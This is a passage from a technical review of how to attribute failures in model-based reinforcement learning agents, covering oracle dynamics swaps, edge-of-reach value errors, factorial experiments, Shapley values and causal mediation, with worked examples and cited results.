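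Sims and colleagues tested whether the failure requires an exact simulator by blending the learned model with the true dynamics, making each predicted next state and reward a weighted average of the two. They used MOPO, another method with a penalty, on the Walker2d medium-expert recordings. As the blend approached the true dynamics, MOPO failed, even though they retuned the penalty's weight from 1 to 200. Retuning can compensate for a penalty that has shrunk but not for one that has fallen to zero. The experiment covers only one dataset and four runs, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of where along the blend it begins.

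Model exploitation can't explain the failure with true dynamics, because there are no model errors to exploit. Sims and colleagues also looked for it with learned dynamics. When they trained an agent on the Walker2d medium-expert recordings without the penalty, it performed poorly and its value estimates rose past $10^{10}$. The rewards it collected inside the model averaged 3.96 per step, the same as in the real environment. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards below 10 per step can't add up to a value above 1,000. The estimates must therefore have come from bootstrapping, not from falsely high rewards in the model.

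### Correcting 0.4% of the values

A much simpler environment allowed a direct test. The agent is a point on a plane, and each action moves it a small step. It starts in a central square and learns from exact dynamics, but its rollouts last 10 steps instead of the full 30. It can therefore reach some positions only on the tenth step.

The agent improved at first, but after about 25 epochs of training, the policy began to aim at positions and actions it had never tried, whose values were too high. By about 160 epochs, it was reaching edge-of-reach states, where nothing could correct it, and its performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary spot on the edge, regardless of the rewards.

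Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states only. These made up 0.4% of the states during training, and correcting their values was enough for the agent to learn a successful policy. Both runs used exact dynamics and equally short rollouts, so the difference comes from the values at those few states. This correction requires knowing the true values, which is easy on an empty plane but impractical for a walking robot. The evidence for the benchmark tasks is less direct.

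### A swap that also removed a safeguard

Switching to perfect dynamics, which lowered the Walker2d score from 87.7 to 7.2, removed the model's errors and, with them, the uncertainty penalty. Designers had added the penalty to guard against model errors, but it probably also kept the policy away from edge-of-reach states, because those states and the model's uncertainty are both more common far from the recordings. Without the penalty, the policy moves toward those states, and the training targets rely on the value function's estimates there. This shift comes from the missing penalty as much as from the new dynamics.

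Sims and colleagues built an agent whose safeguard does not depend on the dynamics model. Reach-Aware Value Learning, or RAVL, drops the penalty and trains several value networks, ten on all but one dataset. Each network learns towards a target that uses the lowest of their estimates:

$$Q^n(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+\gamma\min_{i}Q^i(s',\pi(s')).$$

The networks tend to agree where they have received updates and disagree where they have not, so the lowest estimate is especially cautious at edge-of-reach states. On the plane, the networks disagreed much more at those states, and RAVL learned about as well as the agent with corrected values. On three benchmark datasets, disagreement among the value networks correlated with MOPO's penalty at 0.27 to 0.49. This only partly supports the idea that the penalty had been protecting the values by accident.

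On the Walker2d medium recordings, the two kinds of agent responded to perfect dynamics in opposite ways.

| Safeguard | Learned dynamics | True dynamics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty penalty | 87.7 | 7.2 | −80.5 |
| Lowest of several value estimates (RAVL) | 86.3 | 101.2 | +14.9 |

Starting from the top left cell, changing only the dynamics lowers the score by 80.5 points and changing only the safeguard lowers it by 1.4, but changing both raises it by 13.5. The interaction is $13.5-(-80.5)-(-1.4)=95.4$ points, more than the original agent's score.

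This comparison changes more than the dynamics model and the value function, so it shouldn't be read as a factorial experiment showing an interaction between them. In the top row, the penalty is active on the left but zero on the right. In the bottom row, the researchers retuned a setting that keeps the value networks different from one another, raising it from 10 to 100 for the true dynamics, so some of the 14.9 points may come from tuning. RAVL's value function is also learned, with a different bias, so it isn't an oracle.

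The medium-expert recordings show that the 95.4 is weak evidence about the dynamics model. On those recordings, perfect dynamics lowered RAVL's score from 115.5 to 103.5, yet the same calculation gives an interaction of 95.5. Both interactions mostly reflect the loss of the penalty. Across all nine datasets, RAVL averaged 93.8 with learned dynamics and 96.0 with true dynamics. RAVL's safeguard still works with true dynamics, and errors in the learned model seem to have lowered these agents' average score very little.

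The Walker2d medium recordings lack a test of learned dynamics with neither safeguard. If that agent also collapses, the swap only replaced one collapsing agent with another, and the whole loss of 80.5 points comes from removing the penalty. The medium-expert result suggests this, but a result in *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) makes it unsafe to assume. RAMBO, an agent with short rollouts, has a safeguard that trains the dynamics model towards states of low value. Setting the weight of that safeguard to zero hardly changed the scores and value estimates on nine datasets. An agent with short rollouts and no explicit safeguard therefore doesn't always collapse, although the study was investigating RAMBO's tuning, not edge-of-reach states, and other differences in training may have protected the agent.

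A cleaner swap would keep the old ensemble running alongside the simulator. The simulator would supply the next states and rewards, while the agent's penalty would still be based on the ensemble's uncertainty. Only the accuracy of the transitions would then change.

### Hallucinated values in Dyna

Untrained values can also mislead agents that are free to explore. Dyna agents, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, learn from real experience and also update their value functions with transitions from a learned model. In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) argue that updating the value of a real state towards the value of a simulated one misleads these agents, because the simulated state may be impossible or very rare, in which case its value is arbitrary. They call these hallucinated values.

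They illustrate this with BorderWorld, a square room surrounded by positions the agent can never enter. Moving west lowers the agent's horizontal coordinate by 1 almost everywhere, so a neural network tends to predict the same change beside the wall, which puts the imagined agent inside it. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, reaching the goal earns 1, and the goal is ten moves away. The correct value of heading there is $0.9^9\approx0.39$. If the value estimate starts at 1 for positions the agent has never visited, the imagined move into the wall has a target of 0.9. The agent learns to push against the wall, and since it never gets inside, real experience cannot directly correct the value there.

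Whether imagined experience can correct the wall's value depends on which states the agent updates. If the agent updates every state along a simulated path, it may simulate a move from the wall back into the room and so lower the wall's value, though this can take a long time. If it adds up rewards over several simulated steps and updates only the real state where the path began, the wall's value never changes. The position in the wall then has the same role as position 3 in the corridor.

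Aminmansour and colleagues propose running the model backwards. The model starts from a state the agent has visited and predicts which states could have come before it, and the agent updates the values of those predicted states towards the value of the real state. A badly predicted predecessor still receives a wrong value, but no update target depends on that value. With imperfect models, this version succeeded in BorderWorld, where three forward and backward alternatives failed, and the pattern held in three standard test environments. The results there are weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because multi-step updates also spread reward information faster, which could help even without hallucinated values.

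Perfect dynamics would solve the problem in BorderWorld, because an exact model never puts the agent inside a wall. They would not remove edge-of-reach states, which are real states that rollouts reach only at their last step. Nor would they remove states that the agent can reach but rarely visits, which Aminmansour and colleagues include in their hypothesis. An oracle swap can therefore have opposite effects on the same symptom, an inflated value at an imagined state.

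### Longer rollouts and other remedies

If the trouble comes from the estimate at the end of a rollout, longer rollouts should reduce it, since discounting shrinks that estimate's contribution. Ni and colleagues extend the error result of Sims and colleagues to agents with memory. If the last state of an $H$-step rollout has an error of $\epsilon$ and each update along the way leaves an error of at most $\delta$, the error at the start is at most

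$$\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,\delta+\gamma^H\epsilon .$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the final error shrinks to 95% of its original size after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. The bound applies to values inside the model, so errors in the model's predictions are additional.

Their agent, NEUBAY, has no uncertainty penalty. It learns 100 dynamics models and uses one for each rollout. Its policy has a memory, so it can infer during a real episode which model fits. A rollout continues until the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recordings. On 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

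Ni and colleagues then shortened the rollouts by stopping them at lower levels of disagreement. The table gives average scores on two sets of locomotion tasks.

| Disagreement at which a rollout stops | D4RL, 12 datasets | NeoRL, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Highest in the recordings | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 |

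A lower threshold discards the steps on which the models disagree most, so the predictions that remain should be more accurate on average. The scores fell anyway, and the value estimates in the failed runs were far above the returns the agents achieved. This is the best support for the diagnosis from outside the original paper, because learning got worse as the imagined data got better. The effect may be exaggerated, since the researchers had tuned two other settings for the longest rollouts and did not retune them for the shorter ones.

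Other results from NEUBAY show that long rollouts can't fully replace a penalty. Adding a penalty raised the score on the Hopper medium recordings from 54.2 to 105.8. But on four maze tasks for a simulated ant, even the smallest penalty cut the average score from 43.2 to 5.0, while the shortest rollouts cut it only to 32.7. Ni and colleagues also discuss ADM-v2, a 2026 agent whose rollouts last the whole episode. It does well with a strong penalty, but with a light one, very long rollouts can lower its score. Longer rollouts make the agent depend less on untrained values and more on the model's predictions, so the better rollout length depends on which of the two is worse.

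*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, MAC, designed to avoid this trade-off. Its dynamics model takes a sequence of actions, or chunk, and directly predicts the state at the end of it. With chunks of ten actions, a 100-step rollout needs 10 predictions instead of 100, so errors have fewer chances to compound. A second policy, trained to imitate the recordings, proposes several chunks, and the agent takes the one with the highest value. The imagined actions therefore stay close to recorded ones without an uncertainty penalty. MAC outperformed other model-based offline agents on difficult tasks, especially long ones, with up to 100 million recorded transitions. Park and colleagues changed the model, the policy and the length of the targets together, so this success is compatible with the edge-of-reach diagnosis but doesn't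 test it separately.

An oracle swap would affect each of these agents differently. NEUBAY uses disagreement between its models to determine when a rollout stops. An exact simulator would remove that disagreement, so every rollout would run to the end of its episode. The swap would make rollouts longer as well as more accurate, and a researcher who attributed the whole gain to better predictions would overstate the harm done by the learned dynamics. MAC's main protection against unfamiliar actions is its imitation policy, which the swap would leave in place.

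## Measuring every combination of perfect and learned components

The offline experiments on the Walker2d medium recordings left out one combination, so they could not separate the effect of perfect dynamics from the effect of losing the penalty. In a full factorial design, the researcher prepares a learned and a perfect version of each of $k$ components and runs all $2^k$ combinations under the same conditions. Two components require 4 runs, five require 32 and ten require 1,024.

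Let $N$ be the set of all $k$ components, and let $v(S)$ be the gain over the learned agent when the components in $S$ are perfect and the rest are learned. Then $v(\emptyset)=0$, and $v(N)$ is the gain from making every component perfect. Each perfect component has to be the same in every run. A perfect value function, for instance, gives the true return for a particular way of acting. If we define it for the best possible behaviour in one run and for the current planner in another, the difference between the runs combines the effect of changing the definition with the effect of changing which components are perfect.

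### Removing an error and adding one

Swapping in one perfect component removes that component's errors from the learned agent. A researcher can also start from the perfect agent and put one component's errors back. The two experiments give conflicting results in the three-plan example, where the agent scores 6 with both components learned, 2 with only the dynamics perfect, 6 with only the values perfect, and 10 with both perfect.

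| Component | Gain from perfecting it in the learned agent | Loss from putting its errors into the perfect agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Value function | 0 | 8 | 4 |

With two components, the loss always exceeds the gain by the interaction, which is 8 here. An oracle swap measures the gain, while the usual ablation, which removes a part from a finished system, measures something closer to the loss. Two careful researchers using these two methods could therefore disagree about whether the same agent's dynamics model matters.

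The last column gives each component's main effect, which is its average effect over all settings of the other components. This average may not match the component's effect in any actual agent. For example, the dynamics model's main effect is zero, but replacing the model raises or lowers the score by 4 points, depending on the other components.

### Möbius terms and Shapley values

With more than two components, an interaction can also require three or more of them at once. Möbius terms separate these. For any set $T$ of components,

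$$m(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S).$$

For one component, $m(T)$ is the gain from the single swap. For two, it is the interaction defined earlier, and for three, it is the joint gain minus the single gains and the pairwise interactions. The sum of $m(T)$ over every nonempty subset $T$ of $S$ is $v(S)$, so the terms contain the same information as the table of scores. In the three-plan example, the terms are −4 for the dynamics model, 0 for the value function and +8 for the pair.

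The Shapley value condenses all this into one number per component. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. For component $i$ it is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

The first sum is the average gain from repairing $i$ over all $k!$ orders in which a researcher could repair the components. The second sum shows that this average splits each interaction equally among the components involved. The dynamics model therefore gets $-4+8/2=0$ and the value function gets $0+8/2=4$.

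*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) uses the Shapley value for a similar problem, in which replacing the mechanisms behind a dataset one at a time gives answers that depend on the order of replacement. The paper lists four fairness axioms, and the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all of them. The values sum to the total gain (efficiency). Two components that contribute the same amount to every combination get equal values (symmetry). A component that never changes the score gets zero (null player). If a score is the sum of two other scores, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs (additivity).

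The null-player axiom assigns zero to a component that never matters, but a component that does matter can also get zero if its effects cancel, as the dynamics model's effects of −4 and +4 do here.

### Explaining the score and explaining the failure

The Shapley value assigns all 4 points of the shortfall to the value function, even though the original agent never evaluated z, the only place where that function was wrong. It assigns none to the dynamics model, whose error about plan A caused the failure.

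The arithmetic is right. Explaining all four scores requires explaining why the agent with only perfect dynamics scored 2, and the value function's error at z explains that. But the failure that prompted the investigation happened in only one of the four agents, so explaining all the scores can give a poor account of what caused that failure.

Suppose the researcher could correct the dynamics model's two wrong predictions separately, one for plan A and one for plan C. There are now three components and eight agents.

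| What the researcher corrects | Estimates for A, B, C | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5, 6, 4 | 6 |
| Prediction for A | 10, 6, 4 | 10 |
| Prediction for C | 5, 6, 15 | 2 |
| Value function | 5, 6, 4 | 6 |
| Both predictions | 10, 6, 15 | 2 |
| Prediction for A and value function | 10, 6, 4 | 10 |
| Prediction for C and value function | 5, 6, 2 | 6 |
| Everything | 10, 6, 2 | 10 |

Correcting only the prediction for A recovers the whole loss. The Shapley values are 3.33 for that prediction, −2.67 for the prediction about C and 3.33 for the value function. So even with the dynamics model split into parts, the value function's error, which the original agent never encountered, gets as much blame as the error that misled it. The value function's share also dropped from 4 to 3.33 because the dynamics model was split, although neither the value function nor its oracle changed.

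The original four scores also can't show which repair would be enough. If the learned value function undervalued x too, at 5 instead of 10, all four scores would stay the same. But correcting the prediction for A then wouldn't help, because the agent would estimate A at 5 and still choose B.

*It Pays to Brag?* (2026), a paper on dividing credit for a result, mentions variants of the Shapley value that allow only some orders. If the dynamics model must come first, because its output feeds the value function, its share of the gain is −4 and the value function's is 8. If the value function must come first, the dynamics model's share is 4 and the value function's is 0. The second division matches the cause of the original failure, but a researcher would have no reason to choose that order without already knowing the cause.

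Philosophers and computer scientists also have measures of responsibility that start from causation instead. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), there is wide agreement that an event must be causally relevant to an outcome to be responsible for it. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility depends on the smallest number of other changes that must accompany a change to the suspected cause before the outcome changes. If the outcome is the agent's failure to reach 10, changing either component works only if the other is repaired too, so each gets a degree of one half. This is better than blaming the value function alone, but it still gives half the responsibility to a component that made no mistake.

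Another response is to analyse the particular episode that went wrong. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022) points out that Shapley values for average effects do not apply to an individual change in an outcome. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) therefore starts from one observed sequence of actions and compares its return with the return the agent would have received if default actions had replaced some of them. Anything the replacement does not affect keeps its observed value. This matters when chance plays a large part, but the three-plan example involves no chance, so analysing a single episode gives the same four scores and the same Shapley values.

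### From lesions to repairs

Researchers first developed this kind of analysis to study damage rather than repair. Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does by disabling it, but they miss its role if another part can do the same job. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin addressed this problem in simulated agents whose neural networks had evolved to forage and navigate. They disabled many different sets of neurons, then fitted a contribution $c_i$ for each neuron and an increasing function $f$ so that applying $f$ to the sum of the intact neurons' contributions predicted the agent's performance.

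In a hand-built network of ten neurons, 64 of the 1,024 possible lesions were enough to identify three redundant neurons that single lesions had missed. In three evolved networks, the predictions for new lesions correlated with the results at 0.99 or higher. But the method assumes that a given neuron always changes performance in the same direction. No rising curve can fit the three-plan agent's scores, because repairing the dynamics model lowers the score when the values are learned and raises it when they are perfect.

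Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues used Shapley values, which need no such assumption, in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004). They demonstrated their method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, on a model of a nervous system and on data from experiments that temporarily switch off parts of a brain. Its first versions needed the performance under every combination of lesions, or an approximation to it. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced variants for larger networks and applied them to evolved foraging agents with up to 100 neural elements.

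A later experiment shows that single lesions can mislead. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play the video game Space Invaders. Disabling neuron 0 made little difference. Yet cutting that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, even though disabling the neuron also removes that connection. When they averaged each neuron's effect over many combinations of lesions, neuron 0 was the most important in the network.

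Lesion studies also face a version of substitution-induced shift. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* warns that a perturbation may force a brain into a state that wouldn't occur naturally. Testing every combination adds more of these unnatural states to the average, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

### A portfolio agent and an unresolved null

Alzahrani's October 2026 audit is the closest of these studies to a factorial with oracles. The agent divides money among ten assets in a simulated market that switches between bull, stagnation and crisis regimes, which the agent cannot observe. A detector estimates the current regime, a generator uses the estimate to produce possible returns for the next period, and an allocator chooses a portfolio. The score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility.

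Giving the generator the true regime changed the Sharpe ratio by 0.041 ± 0.153 over 16 random seeds. Alzahrani leaves open whether better regime detection would help this agent, because the generator may mask the benefit. Even with the true regime, the generator reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between bull markets and crises. When the allocator instead received historical returns from the correct regime, the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.465 to 1.141.

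Every run in that second comparison used the true regime, so the clean returns still haven't been tested with the learned detector's estimate. We would need that run to measure how much the detector's errors would lower the performance of an agent that uses the regime well.

The gain from perfect information also depends on what the agent can do with it. In a separate test, policies that knew the regime gained 0.07 ± 0.08 over the best fixed strategy when they could only switch between two portfolios, and 0.28 ± 0.08 when they could choose different weights for each regime.

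Alzahrani ran a full factorial experiment on three parts of the generator's output: the average returns, their covariance, and the set of scenarios. The table gives the gain in Sharpe ratio over six seeds from replacing each combination of parts with clean historical data.

| Clean parts | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | −0.001 | ±0.001 |
| Average returns | +0.020 | ±0.206 |
| Scenarios | +0.079 | ±0.066 |
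| Average returns and covariance | +0.020 | ±0.212 |
| Scenarios and covariance | +0.079 | ±0.066 |
| Average returns and scenarios | +0.221 | ±0.160 |
| All three | +0.218 | ±0.164 |

The average returns and the scenarios seem to help much more together than separately. Alzahrani's estimate of their interaction is 0.120, or 55% of the total gain. (This differs slightly from the Möbius term, 0.122, because Alzahrani's index also includes a share of the three-way term.) But the 95% interval runs from −0.064 to 0.304, or −29% to 139% of the total gain, and those percentages ignore any uncertainty in the total. Alzahrani therefore also leaves the interaction unresolved.

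The Shapley values are 0.080 ± 0.178 for the average returns, 0.139 ± 0.086 for the scenarios and almost exactly zero for the covariance. Only the value for the scenarios is clearly above zero. Measuring all eight combinations makes the calculation exact, but the values are still uncertain because they come from six seeds.

### A role that gains nothing alone

*CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) applied the full design to language models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning had made these models much better at the task, and the researchers wanted to know which abilities accounted for the improvement. They split each attempt into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query and writing the final answer. Each role could be filled by the trained model or the version from before this training, so a single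 attempt could mix the two. The researchers tested all 16 combinations on the same 1,000 questions.

The trained model here is better but not perfect, so it isn't an oracle. The calculation is otherwise the same. For Llama-3.2-3B on a set of factual questions called Natural Questions, training raised the share of exactly correct answers from 12.6% to 44.2%, a gain of 31.6 points. The losses in the table follow from the published Möbius terms.

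| Role | Gain from the trained model in this role only | Loss from the untrained model in this role only | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.1 | 25.7 | 10.3 |
| Search decision | −2.5 | 19.4 | 5.8 |
| Search query | 2.4 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Final answer | 7.0 | 17.8 | 10.8 |
| Sum | 7.0 | 74.3 | 31.7 |

Adding trained reasoning alone raises the score by 0.1 points, but removing it from the trained agent lowers the score by 25.7 points. The gains from adding each trained component alone add up to less than a quarter of the total improvement, while the losses from removing each one add up to more than twice the total. The Shapley values add up to the total improvement, apart from rounding.

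Almost all of reasoning's 10.3 points come from interactions: 5.7 from its half of the pairwise terms, 3.8 from its third of the three-way terms and 0.7 from its quarter of the four-way term. The largest single term is the 8.8-point interaction between reasoning and the search decision. Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that reasoning's share can't be interpreted separately from the decision's. Installing the trained reasoning alone would yield almost none of the 10.3 points.

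Another model, Qwen2.5-3B, gained 18.8 points from trained reasoning alone, close to its Shapley value for reasoning of 20.6. A single swap would have been a good guide for this model, but a researcher couldn't have known that from single-swap results alone.

These interactions also don't show why the roles depend on each other. Trained reasoning may be useful only when the agent makes good decisions about searching, or the untrained model may decide badly when it continues text that another model wrote. The second would be another substitution-induced shift, which could affect all 16 combinations except the two pure ones.

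### Seeds, paired runs and cost

Interactions are harder to measure than Shapley values. In CO-GRAFT, repeating a run could change a score by about one point because of how the software served the models. If each of the 16 scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, a Möbius term for $t$ roles combines $2^t$ scores and has a standard deviation of $2^{t/2}$ points, which is 2 points for a pair and 4 for all four roles. The pairwise term of 8.8 is well above this noise, but the four-way term of 2.8 is not. A Shapley value averages over many comparisons, so its standard deviation is only 0.58 points, even when the interactions that contribute to it are uncertain.

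Liu's May 2026 study of 32 combinations of additions to a language-model agent shows how unreliable a single seed can be. In an agent with tools, the interaction between reasoning and reflection was 0.126 in the full sweep, which used one seed, but 0.045 when the same four configurations were run over ten seeds. The sweep's most striking reversals therefore need repeating before anyone relies on them. In one, reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tools alone but raised it by 0.094 when tools, planning and reflection were already present. The Shapley value for tools, 0.177, is far above the noise, but it includes more than the benefit of searching, because only agents with tools had the command for submitting an answer.

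Paired runs reduce the noise without extra computation. The researcher uses the same starting states and random numbers in every combination and compares the scores seed by seed. For two scores $X$ and $Y$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y),$$

so the difference becomes more precise if an easy market or maze raises both scores. Pairing helps less when a swap soon sends the agent somewhere else, since the later parts of the two runs then have little in common.

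The researcher also has to keep the score from every seed. Alzahrani estimates that clean average returns add 0.142 once the scenarios are clean, which is the most direct evidence on whether clean average returns matter. But only summaries of those runs remain, each relative to the original agent, so no one can calculate an interval for the difference. This was avoidable, since the study's experiments take about 25 minutes on one processor core. Alzahrani writes that 20 to 30 seeds would be enough to determine the size of the interaction.

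Other studies can't simply add seeds, because each extra component doubles the number of combinations, and each combination needs its own training run if the other components retrain after every swap. Researchers can estimate Shapley values with less computation by sampling random orders. For each order, they repair the components one by one and record each change in the score, which takes $k$ runs after the baseline. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orders. Sampling gives an unbiased estimate of each component's share, but it leaves out most of the combinations needed to calculate individual interactions.

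### Objections to the shares

The fairness axioms suit partners who have to divide a payment, and it's reasonable to object that components need no payment. Symmetry and efficiency require dividing every point of an interaction among the components, even if no component can produce it alone. But the Shapley value also has a practical meaning that doesn't depend on fairness. It is the expected gain from repairing a component when an engineer repairs all of them in random order. Engineers seldom work this way. Someone who can make only one repair should look at the single swaps, and in the three-plan example that means leaving both components alone.

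The shares also depend on the version of each component that is replaced. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules of a weak default model with those of a model under test, in all 16 combinations. A module's Shapley value is its contribution relative to the default, so a different default could change the ranking. When the replacements are oracles, they are the same for every agent, but the starting point is still one particular learned agent, so further training changes the shares even if it improves every component.

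Changing the scoring method can also change them. In CO-GRAFT, writing the final answer accounted for 38% of Qwen2.5-7B's improvement on Natural Questions. When answers no longer had to match exactly, its share fell to −5%, because training had mostly taught the model to put its answer in the expected format. The portfolio factorial has a similar weakness because it recorded only the Sharpe ratio, so it can't show whether a repair that raised the ratio also exposed the agent to larger losses.

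Shapley values are additive, so if the score is an average over tasks, each component's Shapley value is the average of its values on the separate tasks. Researchers can examine the separate values first, which can help them notice a misleading average. An overall value of zero could mean that a component never matters, or that repairing it helps on half the tasks and does equal harm on the rest. This check doesn't work for a Sharpe ratio, which is not an average of separate monthly scores. It also doesn't help with the three-plan agent, because the gain and the loss that cancel occur within the same task.

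## Controlling which states the other components are asked about

The factorial experiment on the three-plan agent assigned the whole shortfall to the value function's error at z, a state the original agent never evaluated. Running more combinations can't fix this, because any agent with perfect dynamics and learned values will query the value function at z. A researcher can instead keep the other components frozen and either record how the swap changes the states they are queried on or stop that change from affecting the score.

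### Logging the queries

The simplest design keeps the swap unchanged. The researcher runs the original agent and the swapped agent from the same saved states and records every state that reaches the value function, the plan that led to it, and the estimate the function returns. Both agents have to start each decision from the same state, because otherwise they soon reach different states and their queries differ for that reason alone.

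He and colleagues kept a log of this kind in the pole-balancing task when they stopped MuZero's policy prior from guiding the search. The search's first actions were enough to show that the unguided search departed further from the usual prior, but measuring its larger prediction errors required the true simulator.

Comparing the two agents' logs shows whether a swap changed the value function's inputs. Unfamiliar inputs are a better warning of trouble than changed ones, and they can be found by comparing the new log with the value function's training data. In the three-plan example, two of the three queries change, but only z is unfamiliar.

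Neither comparison measures whether unfamiliar states harm the agent. An unfamiliar state does no damage if the value function underestimates it and a better plan is available, and Spieler and Behnke did find underestimates in TD-MPC2. Averages can also hide the most important queries. TD-MPC2 scores 3,072 plans for each action it takes, and each plan ends in a query to the value function. The average query could look familiar while the highest-scoring plans end in states the value function was never trained on, so the log should list the winning plans separately.

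A log also goes out of date if the agent keeps training. Chang and colleagues compared the actions agents chose at intervals of 1,000 training steps and found that a planner's choices changed much more than those of a policy acting alone. The log and the frozen components therefore need to come from the same point in training.

### Rescoring the same plans

Some of the new queries arise because the planner proposes different actions when its predictions change. To remove that influence, the researcher can save the plans the planner considered with the learned model and rescore them with the simulator. The change in the chosen plan's score then measures the effect of reranking. Rerunning the search with the simulator adds the effect of new proposals, and the two effects sum to the full effect of the swap on that decision.

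Rescoring does not remove the shift in the three-plan example. The agent considers A, B and C both before and after the swap, so there are no new proposals to exclude. With perfect dynamics, plan C still ends in z, the value function returns 15 for it, and the agent scores 2. Rescoring holds the plans constant, but the swap still changes the predicted states that the value function evaluates.

When He and colleagues scored every short action sequence with both the learned and the true model, they avoided this problem by comparing only the rewards and leaving out the value function. Their comparison therefore isolates errors in the model, but only over four to eight steps.

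It also matters which agent produced the saved plans. He and colleagues also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage, and in two of the three tasks, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. If the saved plans come from a weak agent, rescoring them can't show how much perfect dynamics would help with plans that only a better agent would propose.

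### Excluding unfamiliar outcomes or correcting them

With support restriction, the researcher installs the simulator but lets the planner choose only plans whose end states resemble the value function's training data. This rules out C in the three-plan example, so the planner compares A at 10 with B at 6, picks A and scores 10. Perfect dynamics therefore raises the score by 4.

This design estimates the gain from perfect dynamics among familiar outcomes, and it assumes the researcher can tell which outcomes are familiar. The original agent has to follow the same rule, or the swap will add a safeguard along with the better predictions. The same rule can still exclude different plans for the two agents. The learned dynamics model predicts that C ends in u, a familiar state, so the original agent is allowed to consider C but the swapped agent is not. The researcher can exclude C for both agents,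 which in this case leaves the original agent's score at 6.

Many agents already have a softer restriction, such as MuZero's policy prior or the use of the lowest of ten value estimates in Chang and colleagues' agent. Its strength affects the result. In the three-plan example, a penalty that lowers the estimate for z from 15 to 11 changes nothing, while one that lowers it to 9 turns a loss of 4 into a gain of 4. When Chang and colleagues used two value functions instead of ten, their agent's normalized score fell by 0.63 on one set of tasks and by 0.04 on another. They trained a new agent for each setting, so these drops also reflect differences in what the value functions learned.

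Patching keeps every plan available and corrects the value function at selected states. If the researcher sets the estimate for z to its true value of 2, the planner picks A, and perfect dynamics again adds 4 points. The patch raises the swapped agent's score from 2 to 10, so the error at z had lowered that score by 8 points. Sims and colleagues used patching during training, where correcting 0.4% of the values was enough for their agent to succeed.

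The researcher needs the true value of each selected state, which usually means running many episodes from it in the simulator. The researcher also has to select enough states. Suppose a fourth plan, D, ends in a state that is worth 1 but that the value function estimates at 12. Patching z alone would then make the planner switch from C to D, lowering its score from 2 to 1, although the patch is correct. One remedy is to patch the end state of the winning plan, search again, and repeat until the winning plan's estimate is right. Here that takes two patches. This procedure finds only overestimates, because a plan whose estimate is too low may never win.

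Restriction and patching agree in the original example, but they would differ if z were truly worth 12. The table gives the change from the original agent's score of 6.

| Design, with perfect dynamics | z is worth 2 | z is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain frozen swap | −4 | +6 |
| Rescoring the saved plans | −4 | +6 |
| Excluding z | +4 | +4 |
| Correcting the value at z | +4 | +6 |

If z is worth 12, C is the best plan, and the value function's estimate of 15 is wrong but harmless. Patching lets the planner choose C, whereas restriction forbids it and so understates the benefit of perfect dynamics by 2 points. Restriction is therefore most misleading when the agent has not yet experienced the best outcomes, which is likely if it still performs badly.

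### A direct effect and a shift effect

The plain swap loses 4 points, but it gains 4 when the value at z is corrected. This suggests splitting the effect of the swap into a part from better predictions and a part from the value function's errors on new inputs. One way to define such a split is causal mediation analysis, which studies how a cause affects an outcome through an intermediate variable, called a mediator.

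Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The natural direct effect compares taking the drug with not taking it, while each patient takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The natural indirect effect withholds the drug but gives each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. If $x$ is treatment, $x^*$ is no treatment, $Z$ is the mediator and $Y$ is the outcome, then

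$$\text{NDE}(x,x^*)=\mathbb E\big[Y_{x,Z_{x^*}}\big]-\mathbb E\big[Y_{x^*}\big],\qquad \text{NIE}(x,x^*)=\mathbb E\big[Y_{x^*,Z_x}\big]-\mathbb E\big[Y_{x^*}\big].$$

For a component swap, the treatment is perfect dynamics and the outcome is the score. The mediator should be the value function's error on each plan's end state, because those errors are the problem. In the three-plan example, the errors for A, B and C are all 0 with learned dynamics, and perfect dynamics changes only C's error, to +13. If the mediator were instead the set of states that reach the value function, perfect dynamics would have no direct effect in this example, because the dynamics model affects the choice only through those states.

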